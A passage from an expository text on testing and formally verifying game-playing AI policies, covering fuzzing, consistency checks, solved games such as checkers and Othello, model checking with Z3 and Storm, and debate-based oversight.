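*Fuzzing* starts with some inputs and repeatedly makes random changes to them. To fuzz a policy, Eniser and colleagues keep a pool of situations. They usually pick one from the pool, make a few random moves and add the resulting situation if it is different enough from those already there. In the moon-landing game, fully random moves often lead to hopeless situations, so the researchers sometimes drew moves from the policy's probabilities instead. This raised the average number of faults found from 22.5 to 59.1.

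*Search-based testing* also measures how close each input comes to causing a failure and concentrates on the closest. Fluri and colleagues did this for Leela, starting with 1,000 random positions without pawns. In each round, they kept the positions whose values changed most when they rotated the board by 180 degrees, then swapped pieces between those positions and made small random changes. They did this for up to 20 rounds before starting again. With Leela searching 1,600 steps, 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions in their three runs had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of randomly generated ones. So a test on random positions can make a program look several times more reliable than it is under a deliberate search. But many of the positions found this way would never come up in a real game.

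The number of failures can also be misleading. A search that finds one way to make a car crash may return a thousand slight variations of it, all with the same cause. When Eniser and colleagues stopped requiring new situations to differ from old ones, the number of faults found in the moon-landing game rose from 59.1 to 336.2, but they were more alike.

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues therefore search for varied faults. They group tests in which the program behaved similarly, for example by taking a similar path, and keep the starting situation in each group where the program earned the lowest reward. They report that this finds more varied faults than an existing testing program, with no more test runs. Variety would matter in Go too, since a search that returned only ring attacks would have missed the gift attack on KataGo.

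However, search can't replace an oracle. A position from which a chess program always loses may already be lost, so the tester still needs a relation, or an exact answer, to know whether the program made a mistake.

### Which of two answers is wrong?

When a check finds two incompatible answers, a tester can sometimes learn which is wrong by trying both in play. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues automate this in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025). Their method extracts simple rules from a program's behaviour. For example, a Pac-Man program might follow the rule "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there". The same rule should work for the other three directions, but the program may not have learned it for all of them. They force the program to follow all four versions, and if its score improves, they conclude that the program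 had failed to generalise the rule.

They tested programs in six versions of Pac-Man and five driving games. In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the generalised rules significantly improved the score, compared with at most 4% of randomly generated rules. The driving results are less convincing because, although 5% to 16% of the generalised rules helped, random rules did better in three of the five games. The significance threshold was 5%, so a few useless rules will also have passed by chance, which makes the 5% result in one driving game weak evidence.

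More training did little to remove these weaknesses in Pac-Man. Training the programs for twice as long changed their average scores by between −6% and +2%, while enforcing the best combination of rules raised them by 20% to 52%. This suggests that a program won't necessarily correct its own errors, even simple ones, with more training. But these programs all used one learning method and didn't search ahead. A program like AlphaZero, which does, might discover that walking into a wall wastes a move.

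Testers used to write separate software for each method and each game. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that connects to the functions most game simulators use to start a game and make a move. A tester can use it to change the starting situation, alter what the program sees and record what happens, whether one program is playing or several. A language model can also read a simulator's code and propose tests, such as one with stronger gravity.

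Someone still has to choose a valid relation for the tool to use. Gross and colleagues give the example that a spacecraft should use more thrust when gravity doubles. This is reasonable but doesn't have to hold at every moment, so a person would have to look at each violation before calling it a fault. Gross and colleagues also warn that many relations reveal few faults because they test trivial properties or tolerate differences that are too large.

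### Consistent and wrong

A program can pass these tests and still play badly. If it values every position at 0, its values never change when someone mirrors the board, rotates it or plays a move, so it passes all four of Fluri's checks. A better program can also misjudge a kind of position and give it the same wrong value however the board is mirrored or rotated.

A designer can even make a program consistent without correcting it. Suppose a position is winning, so its true value is +1, and a program gives +0.5 for it and −0.1 for its mirror image. If the designer makes the program average the two, it will give +0.2 for both, which is consistent but further from the true value for the original position.

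Fluri and colleagues found a related problem when they asked GPT-4, a language model, to forecast events. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, so the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both together. Serious violations of that rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious inconsistencies between differently worded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A good result on a check that a program's designers have worked to satisfy may therefore be weak evidence of how the program would do on other checks.

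An inconsistency also doesn't necessarily make a program lose a game. If a program values a won position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.4, it may still choose the winning move in both. To find out whether the error matters, someone has to play on from the position or search it more deeply.

The adversary's games against KataGo contain an inconsistency that mattered. The true value of a position assumes perfect play by both sides, so an opponent's move can't lower it for you. When KataGo's estimate of its winning chances collapses after one move by the adversary, at least one of the estimates before and after that move must be far from the truth. A tester could detect this without knowing anything about Go. But the estimate only collapses once a ring is about to be captured, so the tester would first need games in which an opponent had surrounded one.

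## Can it be proved that a policy plays well?

Matches, trained adversaries and consistency tests can reveal a policy's mistakes, but they can't show that none are left. Mazouni and colleagues write that testing "trades exhaustiveness for efficiency". A proof is less efficient because it has to cover every case that could come up. Whether it can be completed depends on how many cases there are and whether one argument can cover many of them at once.

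### Which claim to prove

"Plays well" is too vague to prove, but one could try to prove an exact claim, such as that the policy never enters a forbidden state. For a Go program, the claim might be that it never loses a group of more than 30 stones. Such a program would resist attacks on large rings of stones but could still lose games on points. If every lost final position counts as forbidden, the claim is that the policy never loses.

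One claim about a policy is that it secures a stated result from the starting position. A stronger claim is that it plays perfectly from every position. The difference shows in a small game where players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins. Suppose a policy takes the whole pile when it can and otherwise takes one counter. Moving first from a pile of four, it leaves three, the opponent leaves one or two, and the policy takes the rest, so it always wins. From a pile of five it leaves four, and a good opponent wins, whereas taking two would have let the policy win. But a game that starts with four counters never reaches five, so the policy secures a win from that start without playing perfectly from every position.

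### The cost of following every reply

Suppose the opponent has 10 possible replies at each of 10 turns. To check a fixed policy, a tester has to follow every reply but only the one move the policy makes each turn, which gives 10^10 lines of play. If the tester also had to follow 10 possible moves at each of the policy's 10 turns, there would be 10^20 lines. At a million lines a second, 10^10 lines take about three hours and 10^20 take about three million years.

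The three-hour figure applies only if the policy moves instantly. If it moves first, it has to choose a move in about 1.1 billion different positions, which would take 35 years at one second per move.

A search for a good strategy can come close to the same reduction. To show that a player can get at least a draw, the search needs to find only one good move at each of that player's turns and follow every reply to it. The good moves aren't known in advance, so the search also examines bad ones. According to *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007), the standard method, *alpha-beta search*, in the best case examines about b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d, where b is the number of moves in each position and d is the total number of turns. For b = 10 and d = 20, that is 10^10 instead of 10^20.

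Fixing the policy's moves doesn't help in the same way with proving that it plays perfectly from every position, because the tester also has to know what the alternative moves would have achieved, even in positions the policy never reaches.

Disproving a claim can be much easier than proving it, since a single lost game disproves the claim that a policy never loses. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar difference for problems that involve chance, where one example is enough to show that some policy succeeds with more than a given probability, but showing that none does requires evaluating every policy. The researchers who attacked KataGo needed only one successful adversary, while proving KataGo safe would require ruling out every possible adversary.

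Go has far too many lines of play for a tester to check them all. The board has 361 points, so the opponent has well over 100 replies at each of the first 100 turns. Even 100 replies at each of 100 turns would make 10^200 lines. Many of those lines lead to the same positions, so a tester could check each position just once, but Go has about 10^170 legal positions. If fixing the policy reduced that number to its square root, 10^85 would remain. The tester also wouldn't know which result to prove, because nobody has proved which colour wins with perfect play. One of them must, since White's usual bonus includes half a point and games therefore don't end in draws.

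These counts assume that the tester checks cases one by one. The rule for Nim determines which player can win from any position, without any search. A similar rule for Go would make the count irrelevant, but nobody has found one.

### Checkers and Othello

Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish three levels of solving a game. An *ultra-weak* solution gives the result of perfect play but not a strategy for achieving it. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player can win, but nobody knows how. A *weak* solution includes a strategy that secures the result from the starting position. A *strong* solution gives the result of every position that can arise, as researchers have computed for Awari, a form of Oware.

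Schaeffer and colleagues found a weak solution of checkers, and Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims one for Othello:

| | Checkers | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^28 |
| Positions searched | about 10^14 | about 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Result of perfect play | draw | draw |

The checkers project began in 1989. Its programs worked backwards from the end of the game, as with chess endgame tablebases, until they had a table of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces. They also searched forwards from the start until play reached the table. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so the number of pieces falls quickly. The forward search stored about 10 million positions, each of which required searching about 10 million more.

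Neither the table nor the forward search would have been enough alone. A complete table would have needed 5 × 10^20 entries, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a forward search alone would have examined about 10^21 positions, even under very optimistic assumptions. Better hardware also mattered. The table for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute the first time, but only a month in 2001.

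Othello starts with 60 empty squares. Takizawa's proof worked forwards in three steps:

1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 different positions with 50 empty squares and estimated their results with Edax, a strong Othello program.
2. From these, Takizawa chose 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would prove that the starting position is a draw.
3. To prove those estimates, a supercomputer used a modified version of Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.

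All 2,587 estimates were correct. The square root of 2,958,551 is about 1,720, not far below 2,587, so in the opening the proof came fairly close to the saving that alpha-beta search can achieve at best.

Takizawa could not skip positions just because Edax estimated that one side was clearly winning. Much of the search went into these positions, and some took a long time. Takizawa suggests that Edax's quick estimates may have systematic errors in positions that rarely come up in real games. KataGo made this kind of error when it rated its surrounded rings as safe. A supposed proof that skipped every position where KataGo estimated a 99% chance of winning would have skipped most of the ring attacks.

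Computations this large can go wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues verified their results repeatedly and argue that an error 40 moves into the game would be extremely unlikely to change the final result. Others independently checked some of their results. Takizawa makes a similar argument, adds that nearly all the calculations ran on error-correcting memory, and published the code and data for others to check. These are good reasons to believe the results, though an argument that errors probably don't matter is weaker than a proof.

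A weak solution also leaves some room for better play. The checkers strategy never loses, but if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof doesn't always show how to win. Takizawa's program has the same limitation. Grace points out that checkers programs could presumably still improve after 2007 by beating weaker players more reliably.

The proofs also don't establish whether any learned policy is good. A network that learned Othello might choose a different drawing move than Takizawa's program does, and the tester would then need a new proof for the resulting position.

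### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A neural network's choices come from a long calculation with no obvious structure for a proof to use. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) therefore trained a *decision tree* to imitate the network. A decision tree chooses a move from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle.

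The researchers first let the network play and recorded its moves. They trained a decision tree to predict those moves, giving extra weight to situations where a wrong move would do the most harm. Then they let the tree play, recorded what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, and trained a new tree on all the examples so far. They repeated this many times because a tree that makes small errors reaches situations the network never would.

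The method was tested on a simplified version of Pong. The ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player loses if the paddle misses it at the bottom. The network got the maximum score in 50 test games, and a tree with only 31 nodes also played perfectly in tests.

Bastani and colleagues then described the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as a set of equations and inequalities. They used Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying such a set or shows that none exist. They wanted to prove that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen, within a given range of speeds, would return there within 40 steps. The same reasoning applies after each return, so a proof about 40 steps shows that the policy never loses.

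Z3 found a case where the claim failed. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one rule to the top of the tree, and Z3 then proved that no such case remained. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. Each check took less than five seconds, even though there are infinitely many possible starting positions and speeds.

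The proof applies only to the tree. The original network didn't make the mistake that Z3 found, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it made others. A small tree can imitate a network only if answering a few simple questions is enough to play the game well, and nobody has found a small tree that plays Go like KataGo.

For the real Atari version of Pong, their tree had 769 nodes and also got a perfect score. They couldn't prove that it never loses, because they had no exact description of how the game works. They measured how much five randomly chosen situations could change before the tree chose a different move, which took under three seconds per situation. A tool for checking neural networks directly took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the same situations, and had not finished the fifth after an hour. This kind of stability is poor evidence of good play, since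 a policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly stable.

### Calculating an exact probability

In a game of chance, even a perfect policy may lose sometimes, so the claim to prove is usually about a probability. Suppose two players take turns attacking, each attack succeeds half the time, and the first success wins. Let x be the first player's chance of winning. That player either succeeds at once or, if both players miss, is back at the start, so

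x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × x,

which gives x = 2/3. This one equation covers games of every possible length. *Probabilistic model checking* applies the same idea to many states at once. It needs a complete model of the game, with every state, every move and the probability of each outcome. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain how to use Storm, one of the main programs for this.

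*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) uses the Storm model checker to check learned policies in turn-based games. The method fixes every player's policy, so its model only has to include the states that the chosen moves can lead to. If a policy chooses at random, the method uses its most probable move.

The largest test the checker completed was the end of a simplified Pokémon battle, in which each player had 20 health points left. The check covered 6,720 states and 40,315 transitions between them, took under seven minutes, and gave a 65% probability that the first player would use its last healing potion. When the checker had to consider every legal move, it ran out of memory at 31.5 million states. A full battle, starting from 100 health points, was too large to check even with fixed policies, and Gross stopped the attempt after 24 hours.

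For a simpler game, a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could check models of up to about 100 million states when every move was left open. Checkers has about five trillion times as many positions.

Since Gross fixed both players' policies, the 65% applies only when these two policies play each other. To guarantee a result against every opponent, the checker has to leave the opponent's moves open and calculate the lowest probability that any opponent could cause. This would also give the policy's exact exploitability, but the number of states grows much faster.

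Exact checks can reveal errors that barely affect an accuracy score. In Frozen Lake, a small test game, a player must cross the ice without falling into a hole. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a hypothetical policy that agrees with an expert everywhere except in one state, where it moves into a hole. Its accuracy is nearly perfect, but it may fail often if that state lies on its usual route.

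In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models set the weights of small neural networks directly, without training, and the model checker Storm checked the resulting policies. The first version from each of 18 runs reached the best possible probability for its task. In a separate test that required keeping fuel in reserve, a language model edited one network to agree better with a list of optimal moves. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network now broke the fuel rule. After Storm reported the failure, the language model corrected it in one round.

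*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models that choose the moves themselves. "Memoryless" means a policy's choice depends only on the current state. A program that also uses earlier moves is harder to check, because each possible history may need a separate state.

### An estimate with an error bound

When a game has too many states for an exact calculation, testers can simulate it instead. *Statistical model checking* estimates the probability of success from a random sample of simulated games and calculates how far off the estimate could be. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes a version for neural networks, in which the network chooses the moves and a formal model of the game determines the results.

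For results between 0 and 1, a standard bound says that

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent games are enough for the estimate to be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. To be within 0.01 with 95% confidence, a tester needs 3.69/0.0002, or about 18,400 games. To be within 0.001 takes a hundred times as many.

The number of test games needed doesn't depend on the size of the game, so the method works as well for Go as for tic-tac-toe. 18,400 games would measure KataGo's win rate against one particular opponent to within a percentage point. But as with the rule of three, the bound applies only to opponents like the ones in the test.

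### Questioning a stronger player

Someone who can't check every line might still be able to question someone who has. In the example with 10^10 lines, suppose Alice claims that the policy loses exactly three of them. A judge who can check only one line could test her claim with the help of a rival, Bob:

1. Alice divides her total among the opponent's ten possible first replies. The judge checks that the ten numbers add up to three.
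2. If her total is wrong, at least one of the ten numbers must be wrong too. Bob points to one.
3. Alice divides that number among the ten replies at the next turn, and Bob again points to a wrong one.
4. After ten rounds, only one line is left. The judge plays it out to see whether the policy loses.

If Alice is lying and Bob picks a wrong number every time, the last line will prove her wrong. If she is telling the truth, there are no wrong numbers for Bob to pick. The judge only has to add up ten short lists and check a single game.

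*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debates between two AI systems as a way for people to judge answers that they couldn't work out themselves. In Go, one of the paper's examples, a novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, but a second copy of AlphaZero can reply to it, and the two can play to the end. The novice then only has to count the score.

"AI safety via debate" proves that perfect debaters could convince a fast judge of the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They include finding perfect play in Go on boards of any size, if the number of turns is reasonably limited.

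A judge doesn't even need Bob. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites a 1992 theorem that a fast checker can verify any answer in PSPACE by questioning a single, untrusted prover. In these *interactive proofs*, the checker turns the claim into a statement about formulas and tests them at random points. For example, two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the prover gives the wrong line and the checker picks one of a million points at random, the chance that the wrong line has the correct value there is at most one in a million. A prover who lies about the game has to keep giving wrong formulas, and will almost certainly give an answer that the checker can recognise as wrong.

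These methods reduce the judge's work but not the prover's. To divide her total correctly, Alice needs to know how many losing lines follow each reply, so somebody must have counted all 10^10 lines. Bob needs the correct counts too. In Go, they would need exact results for a tree far too large to search. The 1992 theorem avoids the problem by assuming a prover with unlimited computing power.

A learned policy chooses moves using only its network's estimates and a search of perhaps a few million positions. If two copies of the 2022 version of KataGo debated whether a ring of stones was safe, both would probably rate it as safe, and neither would show the judge how to capture it. One game between them is good evidence about the position only if at least one copy can find the refutation. Irving and colleagues call their results from complexity theory "analogies only" and don't expect learned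 programs to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the prover's work with a version of debate in which the honest side can win using not much more computation than the original problem required, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. But this applies only to problems that were practical to solve in the first place. One could use such a method to check that KataGo's search recommended a particular move, since KataGo can carry out that search, but this wouldn't prove that the move was the best one.

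Debate also assumes that the two sides are equally able and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) says this may be unrealistic and returns to a single prover. Its methods also cover some problems whose answers depend on an outside source such as human judgement, where the 1992 theorem doesn't hold in general. One condition is that a few wrong answers from that source wouldn't change the result. In Go the rules decide who won, so the judge doesn't need such a source, but the prover still has to do the work of proving the claim.

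### The claim and the model

A proof can be correct and still be about the wrong claim. For example, a robot that never moves meets the requirement of having at most a 1% chance of ever colliding with anything. Gross's 2026 paper gives a better requirement, that the robot has at least a 99% chance of reaching its goal without a collision on the way. The mistake may be less obvious in a game than with a robot. A guarantee that a Go program never loses a large group wouldn't rule out the gift attack, which begins with the loss of two stones, though it sounds like a good defence against ring attacks.

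The model can also differ from the real game. In the Pokémon model, each player has one Pokémon and can see the whole state of the battle, unlike in the competition it is based on. The tic-tac-toe model in the same experiments gives players a 10% chance of failing to make a mark on their turn. The Pong proof assumes that the ball never moves too slowly up or down the screen and that there is no friction. Bastani and colleagues also proved that a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart keeps the pole up, but only for ten time steps and with simplified physics.

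Go has several sets of exact rules. A proof that holds under one set of scoring rules might not hold under another, and the first adversary against KataGo won by exploiting a difference between rule sets.

The checker can sometimes allow for uncertainty about probabilities. Storm accepts models in which a probability is a range instead of a single number. If an attack succeeds between 40% and 60% of the time, a tester can calculate the worst result across that range. The tester still has to choose a range that contains the true value, and the calculation can't include events that the model leaves out.
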